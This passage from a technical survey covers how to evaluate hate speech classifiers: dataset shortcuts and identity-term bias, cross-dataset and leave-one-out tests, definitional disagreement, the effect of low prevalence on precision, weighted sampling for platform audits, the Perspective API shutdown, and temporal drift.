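In another experiment, they deleted 25 topic words from the dataset and repeated the cross-validation. Macro-F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. Deleting the 17 original search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. The shortcut probably contributes more to the score than these drops of 4 to 6 points, because the remaining words can still indicate the topic.

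Wiegand and colleagues also noticed that a few authors had written most of the hateful tweets. Two other teams had proposed giving classifiers information about authors, but had tested this only on this dataset, where it was bound to appear effective.

### Identity terms

Names of groups can become shortcuts in the same way. In the Warner data, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts, although only 14% of all posts are abusive. A classifier trained on these posts will tend to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse, with little effect on its held-out score. If each mention is in a separate post, only about 50 harmless posts contain the word, or 1.5% of the dataset, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by 1.5 points.

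Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied this problem in classifiers that detect toxic comments. Their training data came from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They built a synthetic test set to measure how the classifier treated common identity terms, rather than relying on a random sample of those comments. They traced the bias to imbalances in the training data. One remedy is to collect more posts containing the affected word, most of which will be harmless. The Warner data would need roughly 1,200 more harmless posts containing "Jew" to bring the rate of abuse among posts with that word down to the average.

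*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the resulting errors. Toxicity classifiers judged "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless. More recent models also react to the name of the group. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) reports how its classifier scored sentences that called different groups stupid. The estimated probability of hate ranged from 0.53 for white people to 0.69 for Jews.

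### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a classifier on one dataset and test it on another, separately collected one. Wiegand and colleagues did this for all 30 ordered pairs of their six datasets. The table gives macro-F1, with each dataset's cross-validation score in italics on the diagonal.

| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem and Hovy | Kumar |
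|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | *88.2* | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | *87.3* | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | *83.3* | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | *71.8* | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem and Hovy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | *80.5* | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | *70.4* |

The average score is 80 when the training and test posts come from the same dataset and 63 when they come from different ones. Differences in difficulty between the datasets can't explain this 17-point gap. Among the pairs of different datasets, each dataset supplies the training posts in five and the test posts in another five, so those differences cancel out.

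Differences in difficulty and label consistency do matter within a single pair of datasets. The classifier trained on Kaggle scores 88.2 on Kaggle and 62.5 on Kumar, a drop of about 26 points. But a classifier trained on Kumar itself scores only 70.4 there, so about 18 of those points reflect harder material or less consistent labels, and about 8 reflect the change of source.

Classifiers trained on one of the datasets that began with random samples (Kaggle, Founta and Razavi) do fairly well on the other two, scoring from 70 to 86. Among the other three datasets, scores run from 53 to 62. Some classifiers are barely useful outside their own dataset. The one trained on Warner scores 54.8 on Kaggle, where flagging nothing would score about 47. Training set size doesn't explain the pattern. The classifier trained on Razavi's 1,525 posts scores 11 points higher on Kaggle than the one trained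 on Waseem and Hovy, which has more than 16,000.

The six datasets differ in platform as well as in sampling. To separate the two, Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew random and topic-based samples of 20,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, and did the same for the commenting platform Civil Comments. Averaging the F1 scores they report for the two classes gives 81 for random and 75 for topic-based samples from Wikipedia, and 65 and 62 for Civil Comments. The source therefore affected the scores more than the sampling method did. But they used cross-validation within each sample, so their experiment doesn't show whether topic-based sampling makes a classifier worse on other data. Their topics, which included politics, religion and feminism, were also much broader than women commentating on football.

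Cross-dataset tests soon gave similar results for neural networks. Yin and Zubiaga describe a network that had beaten earlier systems on six datasets but lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 when another team tested it across datasets. A plain LSTM lost less. Arango and colleagues found a similar drop when they tested two systems on HatEval.

From 2019 researchers increasingly used BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned on labelled posts. In Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, BERT's macro-F1 fell by 2 to 30 points across four datasets, according to Yin and Zubiaga's review. The smallest losses show that some datasets are close substitutes for each other. Classifiers trained on Founta worked well on OLID, a dataset of offensive tweets, and vice versa. Swamy and colleagues also report that a classifier may generalise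 less well when more harmless posts are added to its training data to imitate real proportions.

Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021) compared BERT with several other models in a study of how well classifiers of hateful, toxic and offensive posts carry over from one dataset to another. BERT and its smaller relative ALBERT tended to generalise best. But Yin and Zubiaga note that simpler classifiers beat neural networks on some pairs of datasets, and they warn against ranking models on this evidence because few of the studies used the same datasets.

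### Fine-tuned and prompted models since 2025

Larger language models have reduced the losses, but held-out scores still don't predict which models will do well on other datasets. Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the Implicit Hate Corpus, a set of tweets in which American extremist groups express hatred indirectly. They then tested the models on ToxiGen, which consists of machine-written statements about minorities, and on DynaHate, which consists of posts written to fool a classifier. For comparison, the last two columns of the table give the same models' scores after training on ToxiGen and DynaHate themselves. All figures are macro-F1.

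| Model | Parameters | Held-out score | ToxiGen | DynaHate | Trained on ToxiGen | Trained on DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.56 billion | 79.6 | 71.3 | 58.9 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Stella | 1.5 billion | 79.7 | 80.2 | 63.2 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| Jasper | 2 billion | 81.7 | 80.8 | 63.9 | 87.5 | 88.9 |
| NV-Embed | 7 billion | 81.2 | 84.8 | 72.6 | 86.7 | 90.4 |

The held-out scores differ by only 2 points, but the best and worst models are almost 14 points apart on each of the other two datasets. A team with only the held-out test would have little reason to choose NV-Embed, which has more than twelve times as many parameters as E5. Size doesn't fully explain the results, though, because Gemma-7B, a text-generating model about as large as NV-Embed, scored 77.8 on the held-out test but only 65.0 on ToxiGen and 55.2 on DynaHate.

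*xList-Hate* contains a more extreme case. It reports AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful post higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. After fine-tuning on HateXplain, the 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral had a held-out AUC of 0.924 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had 0.915. On HateCheck, a set of short written test cases, Gemma scored 0.950 and Mistral 0.524, barely better than chance. Mistral did very well on HateCheck after training on a different dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, so the model was capable of the task. A single bad training run may have caused the failure, but it could not be predicted from Mistral's held-out score, which was slightly higher than Gemma's.

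Smaller models still score much lower on other datasets. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on three datasets. Each version reached a macro-F1 of 80 to 82 on its own dataset's test set. The version trained on Measuring Hate Speech, which contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, scored 42.9 on DynaHate and 27.3 on HateCheck, where a program that flagged nothing would score about 24.

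Language also affects transfer. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3-8B for each of 14 languages and tested each copy on all 14. The English model had a macro-F1 of 96 in English, 78 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German. Because each language has its own dataset, these drops reflect a change of dataset as well as language. Training on the target language wasn't always best. The Arabic and Indonesian models both beat the Persian model on Persian posts, perhaps because the Persian model had only about 2,000 training examples and the other two had 9,000 each.

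Prompted models' scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. Paschalides and colleagues prompted OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with each dataset's own definition of hate speech. The model's macro-F1 was 97.6 on HateCheck, 89.7 on DynaHate, 77.6 on HateXplain and 68.2 on Measuring Hate Speech.

Changing the benchmark can turn the best of several ready-made detectors into the worst. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran four detectors on four benchmarks. On HateBenchSet, a collection of machine-written posts, Meta's Llama Guard 3 had the highest F1, at 85.3, and a model called Detoxify had the lowest, at 75.4. On Measuring Hate Speech, Detoxify had the highest, at 71.8, and Llama Guard 3 had the lowest, at 55.5. Differences in the proportion of hateful posts can cause part of such a change.

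Training a classifier on a different hate speech dataset can still be much better than not training it. *xList-Hate* reports results for three versions of Gemma 3 on HateXplain. The untrained version, given a simple prompt, had an AUC of 0.605, the version trained on Measuring Hate Speech had 0.844, and the version trained on HateXplain itself had 0.915. The prompted score may be somewhat too low because the model wrote a justification before answering, which probably pushed its stated probabilities towards 0 or 1 and made it harder to rank the posts.

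### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A test on one other dataset may say more about that pair of datasets than about the classifier. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation uses a whole collection. Researchers train on every dataset but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until each dataset has had its turn. With K datasets, this gives K scores:

scoreᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ), for i = 1, …, K

Here Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on the others, and M is the chosen metric. The spread of the scores shows how much performance varies with the source. Training on many datasets also weakens any shortcut that works in only one of them. But the datasets must not share examples. Edman and colleagues used 36 datasets that draw repeatedly on the same platforms, and they removed 25,147 duplicates from the training examples, or 3.7% of the total.

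The cleanest measurement of the gap between this method and a random split comes from a related task, distinguishing malicious prompts from ordinary ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers for this task using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The main classifier was a logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations for each prompt. Fomin kept the classifier and its settings the same and changed how the data were divided. AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. This means the classifier ranked 0.4% of pairs of malicious and ordinary prompts the wrong way round in the first case and 8.8% in the second. Across four language models, the gap in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

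Fomin also trained a classifier to tell which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using features extracted from the activations, and 89% using the raw activations. Several of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and several others only ordinary ones, so recognising the source was often enough to get the label right. But the gap was still 12.5 points on the five datasets that had a substantial share of both classes.

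Edman and colleagues ran a leave-one-dataset-out test for hate speech with a 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen3, using nine test datasets with 17 tasks in total. The average score was 70.3 when the training data included the target dataset's training set, 56.4 when it did not, and 50.4 when they prompted the original model without further training.

The gap of 14 points overstates the difficulty of moving to a new dataset, because some of the tasks, such as sorting sexist posts into detailed categories, had no equivalent in the other datasets. In five of the datasets, the main task is a yes-or-no question about whether a post is hateful, sexist, misogynistic or offensive. On those five tasks, the average score was 78.2 with the dataset included and 73.2 without it, a gap of 5 points. Prompting alone averaged 67.4.

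### When datasets disagree about what counts as hate

Some of the drop in performance in these tests comes from differences in how the datasets define hate speech. DynaHate's guidelines, for example, exclude attacks on people for being men, white or heterosexual, whereas the definition in Measuring Hate Speech covers hostility based on any innate characteristic. A classifier that learned the Measuring Hate Speech definition perfectly would be marked wrong on DynaHate each time it flagged an attack on men.

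Several findings suggest that disagreement of this kind is common. Fortuna and colleagues found that classifiers transferred better for broad labels such as "toxic" or "offensive" than for hate speech, whose definition is more contested. Yin and Zubiaga describe an earlier comparison of the words typical of each class, in which posts labeled hate speech in Davidson and colleagues' dataset were very different from the racism and sexism in the Waseem and Hovy data, and fairly close to hate speech in HatEval.

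Three of the tasks in Edman and colleagues' results come from different datasets but all involve deciding whether a post is aimed at a particular target. On each, the model trained on the other datasets did worse than the model with no training. The researchers suggest that annotation guidelines or collection methods may be responsible. Targeted posts make up 51% of the relevant training posts in one dataset, and 85% and 88% in the other two.

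The scores of prompted models support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Sol was not trained on a particular hate speech dataset for this task, so shortcuts from such training probably don't explain its macro-F1 of 68.2 on Measuring Hate Speech. DistilBERT, a far weaker model, scored at least 80 there after training on the dataset's labels, probably because it had learned which posts the annotators counted as hate speech. On HateXplain, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the posts labeled "hate", but only 49% of the posts it flagged had that label. Luna seems to have used a broader definition of hate speech than the annotators did.

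But disagreement over definitions can't explain everything, because no reasonable definition would make 70% of ordinary tweets about football abusive. Wiegand and colleagues also checked those tweets themselves.

Cheremetiev and colleagues' table provides another check, because E5 and NV-Embed were trained and tested on the same labels. A conflict between the labels of two datasets should lower both models' scores. NV-Embed scored 84.8 on ToxiGen, only 2 points less than after training on ToxiGen itself, so the conflict there probably has little effect. E5 lost 11 points in the same comparison, and most of that loss must have another cause. On DynaHate, NV-Embed lost 18 points and E5 lost 27. Disagreement about labels could account for up to about 18 points there, so at least 9 of the points E5 lost need another explanation.

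Paschalides and colleagues tested the effect of definitions in an evaluation they call HateDecide. If written definitions were the main source of disagreement, a model should match a dataset's labels better once it has that dataset's definition. They ran seven models on four datasets, with and without the definition and a description of the labels. Agreement with the labels improved significantly in 8 of the 28 comparisons, declined significantly in 8 and showed no clear change in 12. In the six models that choose from a fixed list of answers, supplying a definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of the predictions. One model changed its answer on 21% of the DynaHate posts, correcting errors on 7% and introducing errors on 14%. Even a model trained specifically to apply written policies agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when it was given the definition.

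This is evidence against a simple fix, but it doesn't rule out disagreement about labels. Annotators may not have followed the written definition closely, in which case a model that did follow it would score worse. HateXplain uses Davidson and colleagues' three classes without stating an exact definition, so HateDecide substitutes their definition. The models may also have applied the definitions badly. Those with a known size had at most 9 billion parameters, and the comparison didn't include GPT-6 Sol or GPT-5.6 Luna.

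### How to separate the two causes

A study could separate the causes by having annotators label the same posts under both definitions. Suppose a classifier trained on dataset A correctly labels 85% of A's held-out posts, but its predictions match B's labels on 65% of 1,000 posts from dataset B. The researchers then ask A's annotators to label the same 1,000 posts under A's guidelines, and the predictions match 76% of the new labels. Of the 20 points lost, 11 come from the difference between the two sets of labels and 9 from the difference in posts.

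The posts from B may also be harder to judge. To find out, the researchers would train a second classifier on other posts from B, again with labels from A's annotators. If it scored 80%, harder posts would account for 5 of the 9 points and a failure to generalise for only 4. With 1,000 test posts, Hoeffding's margin is about 4 points on each score, which would leave differences this small uncertain, so a real study would need several thousand test posts.

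A simpler design keeps one set of guidelines and changes only the source of the posts. Measuring Hate Speech would suit this because its comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter were all labeled under the same definition. Researchers could train a classifier on the YouTube and Reddit comments and test it on the Twitter ones. Because the written definition stays the same, any drop in performance would have to come from the posts or from annotators applying the guidelines differently.

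Paschalides and colleagues recommend labelling the same texts under several definitions and recording each criterion separately, such as whether a post targets a group and whether it is abusive. Researchers could then tell whether a classifier had missed the abuse or used a different list of protected groups. A platform's task is simpler because only its own policy matters. If it has no labelled posts of its own, Paschalides and colleagues suggest starting with a strong ready-made model and checking it on a sample labelled under that policy.

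## Rare hate speech and tests on random samples of a platform

A second dataset usually contains a far higher share of hate speech than a platform does. Hateful posts make up 42% of the HatEval test tweets and 5.8% of the Davidson data, but on average well under 1% of tweets chosen at random. Precision falls when hateful posts are rarer, as it did for the keyword classifier, and on a platform it can fall drastically.

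### How prevalence changes precision

Write r for recall, f for the false-positive rate (the share of non-hateful posts that the classifier flags) and π for prevalence. Out of all posts, a fraction rπ are hateful and flagged, and a fraction f(1 − π) are non-hateful and flagged. Precision is the hateful share of everything flagged:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

A classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has 84% precision on a test set where a quarter of the posts are hateful, but only 10% on a platform where 0.7% are. In 100,000 posts from that platform, it catches 560 of the 700 hateful ones and wrongly flags 4,965 of the other 99,300. To reach 50% precision there with the same recall, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.56%.

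An ordinary held-out test set is too small to show whether a classifier meets that target. Suppose the set has 2,000 posts, of which 1,500 are non-hateful, and the classifier wrongly flags 8 of those. The measured false positive rate is 0.53%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23% to 1.05%. At 0.7% prevalence and 80% recall, precision could then be anywhere from 35% to 71%.

The formula applies test results to a platform correctly only if recall and the false-positive rate are the same on both, which is the label shift assumption. The false-positive rate often differs because it depends on the mix of non-hateful posts. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of offensive posts and 0.5% of neutral ones. In the Davidson data, about four fifths of the non-hateful tweets are offensive, so the overall false-positive rate would be 8.1%. On a platform where only 5% of non-hateful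 posts are offensive, it would be just under 1%, and precision at 0.7% prevalence and 80% recall would be 37%. That is still poor, but much better than the roughly 6% calculated from the Davidson rate.

### Two samples from one day on Twitter

Measuring how well a classifier works in practice requires a labelled random sample of a platform's posts, large enough to include some hate speech. The best-known attempt is HateDay, a dataset that a team led by Manuel Tonneau published in 2025. The team took all the tweets posted on 21 September 2022 and drew twelve random samples of 20,000, one for each of eight languages and one for each of four countries with many English-speaking users. Three annotators labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, and each sample contained between 31 and 430 hateful tweets.

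The team ran existing hate speech classifiers on the HateDay samples, on academic datasets and on functional tests, which are short cases written to check specific abilities. Mean average precision was 87.2% on the functional tests, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

With 31 hateful tweets, a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the results for single samples are rough. With 430 hateful tweets, the margin is about 5 points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tweets come from one day on one platform, when people may have been arguing about unusual topics.

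In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) used more labelled tweets from the same day. For each language and country, they took 30,000 random tweets, plus 15,000 chosen with probability proportional to the likes, replies and shares they had received within ten minutes, for a total of 540,000. Annotators applied Twitter's policy at the time, and the first author checked every tweet that any annotator had marked as hateful.

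Under these rules, average prevalence across the eight languages was 0.29%. Since both studies sampled the same day, the difference from 0.7% presumably comes mostly from how they defined and checked hate speech. The classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have 10% precision at 0.7% prevalence and 4.4% at 0.29%.

### How much of the gap comes from the metric

These three scores are not directly comparable, because random guessing earns an average precision equal to the share of cases that are hateful. On HateDay guessing would score 0.7%, so the classifiers scored about 13 times the chance level. If the functional tests have the same mix as HateCheck, where about 69% of the cases are hateful, 87.2% is only about 1.3 times the chance level.

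The chance level for the academic datasets depends on how much hate speech they contain. In *From Languages to Geographies*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 75 datasets in the same eight languages and noted that the usual ways of building them greatly over-represent hateful posts. However, the exact share of hateful posts in HateDay's comparison matters for what follows.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much average precision should fall from prevalence alone. Suppose the classifier's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for hateful posts and one for the rest, with their centres d standard deviations apart. Then

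AP = ∫₀¹ πu / (πu + (1 − π) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − d)) du

where u is recall and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The separation d describes how well the classifier tells the two groups apart, whatever the prevalence.

If 20% of the academic posts were hateful, an average precision of 40% implies a separation (d) of about 0.8, which would give an average precision of about 2% at 0.7% prevalence. If 10% were hateful, the same calculation gives about 6%. The measured 9.4% is higher than both, so on these assumptions the classifiers separated hateful from other posts better on random tweets than on academic data. The separation would be equal if 6% or 7% of the academic posts were hateful. If fewer were, some of the drop in average precision would reflect worse separation on random tweets.

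The model is crude because real scores don't form neat bell curves and 9.4% is an average over samples with very different prevalence. But the larger sample supports the same conclusion without the model. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Flagging that 3.2% would give a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of about 3.1%. At 0.29% prevalence, precision would be 4.5%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 80% in a dataset where a fifth of the posts were hateful.

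Prevalence could therefore explain the whole drop from 40% to 9.4%. Discrimination probably did not look worse because most random tweets are nothing like hate speech and are easy to rank low, while academic datasets contain many borderline posts. Inconsistent labels probably also lower the academic scores. The *english hate speech superset* merges English datasets with different annotation schemes and reduces their labels to hateful or not hateful.

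None of this makes the classifiers more useful to a platform. If a platform removed every tweet in that top 3.2%, more than 95% of the removals would be mistakes.

### What the classifiers rank above hate speech

The most common mistakes near the top of the ranking are offensive posts that do not attack a protected group. Tonneau and colleagues read the non-hateful tweets among the top 0.5% of scores and found that posts of this kind made up, on average, 38% of all tweets in that range. Other mistakes quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, or depended on context or unusual spelling. Davidson and colleagues had found in 2017 that offensive language was hard to separate from hate speech, but the problem is larger on a platform, where offensive posts far outnumber hateful ones.

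HateDay found the same confusion, and also a mismatch between the groups that academic datasets focus on and the groups attacked most in the random samples. A classifier that has seen thousands of attacks on one group and almost none on another can do well on its own test set and still miss much of the hate on a platform. Geography is one source of such mismatches. The 2024 survey found that tweets in English hate speech datasets came mainly from users in the United States and Britain, those in Arabic datasets from users in Jordan, and those in Spanish datasets from users in Chile and Spain.

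Performance also varied by language. The table gives the best average precision for each of the eight languages in the larger study. In every language, the best classifier was the identity-attack score from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw.

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | Best average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 31% |
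| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 2% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 28% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 8% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 12% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 11% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 8% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 21% |

Scores can be compared directly between languages whose samples had a similar prevalence of hate speech. The classifier scores 31% on French against 2% on Turkish, 12% on German against 8% on Arabic, and 21% on Portuguese against 8% on Indonesian. It does better on the European language in each pair, though the samples for the last two pairs contained few hateful tweets. At the least, the classifier really is much worse at recognising hate speech in Turkish than in French. English and French scores can't be compared directly, because hate speech was three times as common in the French sample.

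These figures are also slightly flattering, because the researchers chose the best classifier for each language by its score on the same tweets.

### A newer model on the same tweets

The larger study also tested GPT-5.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, by giving it a definition of hate speech and asking whether each tweet met it. The model found most of the hateful tweets in some languages, but only with very low precision. When only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, even a low error rate can cause this. A model with 80% recall must wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 430 non-hateful tweets for at least half of its flags to be right.

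Part of the shortfall may come from a difference in definitions, as in the cross-dataset tests. GPT-5.1's prompt defined hate speech to include subtle or implicit negativity towards a group, and listed age, disability and serious disease among the protected characteristics. The annotators' main definition covered violence and direct attacks, and named race, ethnicity, nationality, religion, gender and sexual orientation. A model that followed the prompt would therefore flag some tweets that the annotators had correctly labelled non-hateful under Twitter's policy. GPT-5.1 also gave no scores, so the researchers could not test whether a stricter threshold would have helped.

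GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better, but they are hard to test on the same tweets. X's terms do not allow the researchers to publish the texts, so the public files from the larger study contain tweet IDs and labels, and users have to download the tweets from X. A fifth of the hateful tweets had disappeared within five months of posting. A later test would cover only the tweets that remain, which may not be typical.

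### How much people would have to review

A classifier that is too imprecise to remove posts automatically can still help human moderators choose which posts to read. Half of the hateful tweets are among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so moderators who read only those would find about 16 times as much hate speech per hour as they would by reading tweets at random.

Finding most of the rest takes much more work. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that finding 80% of the hateful tweets in the eight languages would take 26,654 moderators, if each read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and three people read each tweet. They would read about 7.1 million tweets a day, or 7% of the total, and roughly one in 40 of those would be hateful. Their wages would equal 16.6% of Twitter's 2021 revenue, or 5.5% if only one person read each tweet.

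Moderation would cost less if it focused on the tweets people see. Two thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, and the most popular 11% received 80% of all such reactions. If moderators ranked tweets by both score and early reactions, they could prevent 80% of the engagement with hate speech at a cost of 7.9% of revenue, again with three people reading each tweet. This assumes that they act soon after a tweet appears and recognise every hateful tweet they read.

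The choice between the two aims also affects testing. A classifier that misses only obscure posts and one that misses only viral posts could have the same recall, but the second would expose far more people to hate speech. A platform that wants to limit exposure should weight each post by its views.

### Measuring performance on live posts affordably

A team that wants to test a classifier on its own platform could label a random sample, as these studies did. If 0.7% of posts are hateful, the team would need to label about 28,600 posts to find 200 hateful ones. With three annotators per post, each labeling 100 posts an hour, that is roughly 860 hours of work, and the team would have to repeat it as the platform changes.

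The alternative is to sample more heavily where hate speech is likely and then correct for having done so. The team gives each post i a known probability pᵢ of selection, which is higher for posts with high classifier scores. It labels the posts selected and counts each one 1/pᵢ times. A post that had a 1 in 16 chance of selection stands for 16 posts on the platform. Let yᵢ be 1 if the post is hateful and cᵢ be 1 if the classifier flags it, and 0 otherwise. With N posts on the platform and sums over the labelled posts, the estimates are

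prevalence = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/pᵢ

precision = Σ (yᵢcᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (cᵢ/pᵢ)

recall = Σ (yᵢcᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ (yᵢ/pᵢ)

The prevalence estimate is unbiased for any probabilities above zero. The estimates of precision and recall are each a ratio of two estimates, so they have a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

To see what this saves, suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 7,000 are hateful. The classifier flags the 32,000 highest-scoring posts, which include half of the hateful ones, much as in the Twitter study. Its true precision is therefore 10.9% and its true recall 50%. The table compares four ways of sampling, with approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

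| Posts labelled | Total labels | Hateful posts found | Margin on precision | Margin on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28,600 | 200 | ±2.0 | ±6.9 |
| Random | 6,000 | 42 | ±4.4 | ±15 |
| 2,000 flagged, 4,000 unflagged | 6,000 | 233 | ±1.4 | ±13 |
| 2,800 flagged, 16,100 unflagged | 18,900 | 364 | ±1.2 | ±6.9 |

Weighted sampling reduces the labeling needed to estimate precision more than it does for recall. A team that needs only precision can label 1,000 flagged posts and no others, for a margin of error of about 2 points. The third design finds more hateful posts than the large random sample with about a fifth of the labels, but its margin on recall is almost twice as wide. Matching the large random sample's margin on recall would still take 18,900 labels, only a third fewer. Dividing the unflagged posts further by score would reduce that number, because some of the missed hate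 speech scores just below the threshold.

Hateful posts with low scores make recall hard to estimate. In the third design, the 4,000 unflagged posts contain only about 14 hateful ones, and each stands for 242 posts on the platform, so one more or one fewer changes estimated recall by almost 2 points. Suppose 500 of the hateful posts that the classifier missed on the platform use a new code word. The sample would contain two of them on average, but there is about a 13% chance that it would contain none, and then the team would not learn that the code word exists.

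Weighting can't correct for posts that had no chance of selection. Tonneau and colleagues chose the tweets in their second set of samples in proportion to early reactions, so the two thirds of hateful tweets without any reactions could never appear, and the researchers had to use the random samples to describe hateful tweets as a whole. A team that samples by classifier score can avoid this by giving every post some minimum probability of selection. It can also raise the probability for posts that users have reported or that a second, quite different classifier scores highly, so that the sample is more likely to include hateful posts the first classifier misses.

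Labelling errors also matter more when hate speech is rare. If annotators wrongly mark just 0.2% of non-hateful posts as hateful, they create about 60 false examples in a sample of 30,000, about as many as the 58 hateful tweets in the English sample. Checking every post marked hateful a second time, as in the Twitter study, removes most of these errors with little extra work, but it doesn't catch hateful posts that all the annotators overlooked. Those omissions are more serious in a weighted sample, where one post may represent hundreds.

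### What platforms disclose

Platforms could do all this more easily than outsiders, since they have every post and already pay people to review some of them. But they mostly publish information about their own activity. X (formerly Twitter) reported how many moderators it had in 2023 for six of the eight languages in the study, and its figures for 2024 imply that 31% of manual moderation decisions concerned hate speech. In its last transparency report before Elon Musk bought the company, covering the second half of 2021, Twitter presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most often.

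Measuring recall from a count of enforcement actions requires an estimate of how much hate speech there was. Tonneau and colleagues supplied one by looking up their tweets five months later. About 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Another 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the accounts, and 11.8% had been deleted individually, but the data don't show whether Twitter or the user deleted them. Twitter's enforcement therefore removed between about 9% and 20% of the hateful tweets that were online when the researchers collected them. Even this range may overstate enforcement against hate speech, because hateful tweets were only slightly more likely to disappear than others. According to leaked documents, Facebook removed about 5% of hateful content in 2021.

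A platform could remove 5% of its hate speech and truthfully report that software had found almost all of what it removed. An outsider would need estimates of prevalence, precision and recall to judge the platform's classifiers, along with the definition of hate speech, the sampling method and the margin of error. Regulators have started to enforce disclosure rules, though not for these figures specifically. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

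### The end of Perspective API

Outside researchers are about to lose Perspective API, their most common point of comparison. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the API's last day and rules out direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. In 83 of them, researchers evaluated Perspective or compared it with their own systems. It was free, worked in 18 languages and did better than academic classifiers on random tweets, although its results on those tweets were poor in absolute terms.

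Perspective API's scores were never a stable measure, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users version numbers. When another team rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number classed as toxic fell by 49%. A difference between two years' results could therefore come from a change in the classifier rather than a change in the posts.

Perspective's scores were also easy to misread because Jigsaw normalised them on data that were half toxic and half not. If a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of hate speech on such balanced data, the odds would be 9 to 1. On a platform with 0.7% prevalence, the same score would give odds of 9 × 0.007 / 0.993, or a chance of about 6%. In practice, the scores were not calibrated this way even on balanced data, and Perspective's main score measured toxicity, which includes mere rudeness.

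Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not on new posts. Of the possible replacements, the open-source Detoxify covers only seven languages and was trained on Jigsaw's data, while OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation service without notice, as happened with Perspective. Models such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition of hate speech, but the results depend on the exact wording. A team that samples a new day of posts in 2027 will need a different classifier from the one that did best in 2022, and to compare the two days fairly, it will have to run the new classifier on the 2022 tweets that are still available.

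## Hate speech that changes over time

A labelled sample from one day shows how well a classifier works on that day. By the time a team has labelled the posts, trained a classifier and deployed it, people are writing about other things. A random split hides this problem because it mixes old and new posts, so the classifier is tested on posts from the same arguments it trained on. To measure the effect of time, researchers train on earlier posts and test on later ones.

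### What changes

The topics people argue about usually change fastest. In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a doctored video that circulated on Twitter in 2020 and seemed to show the journalist Ghada Oueiss naked in a jacuzzi. Many hateful messages about the jacuzzi followed, and nothing in older training data would have linked that word with abuse. This is covariate shift, since the messages were new but annotators in 2019 would have given them the same label.

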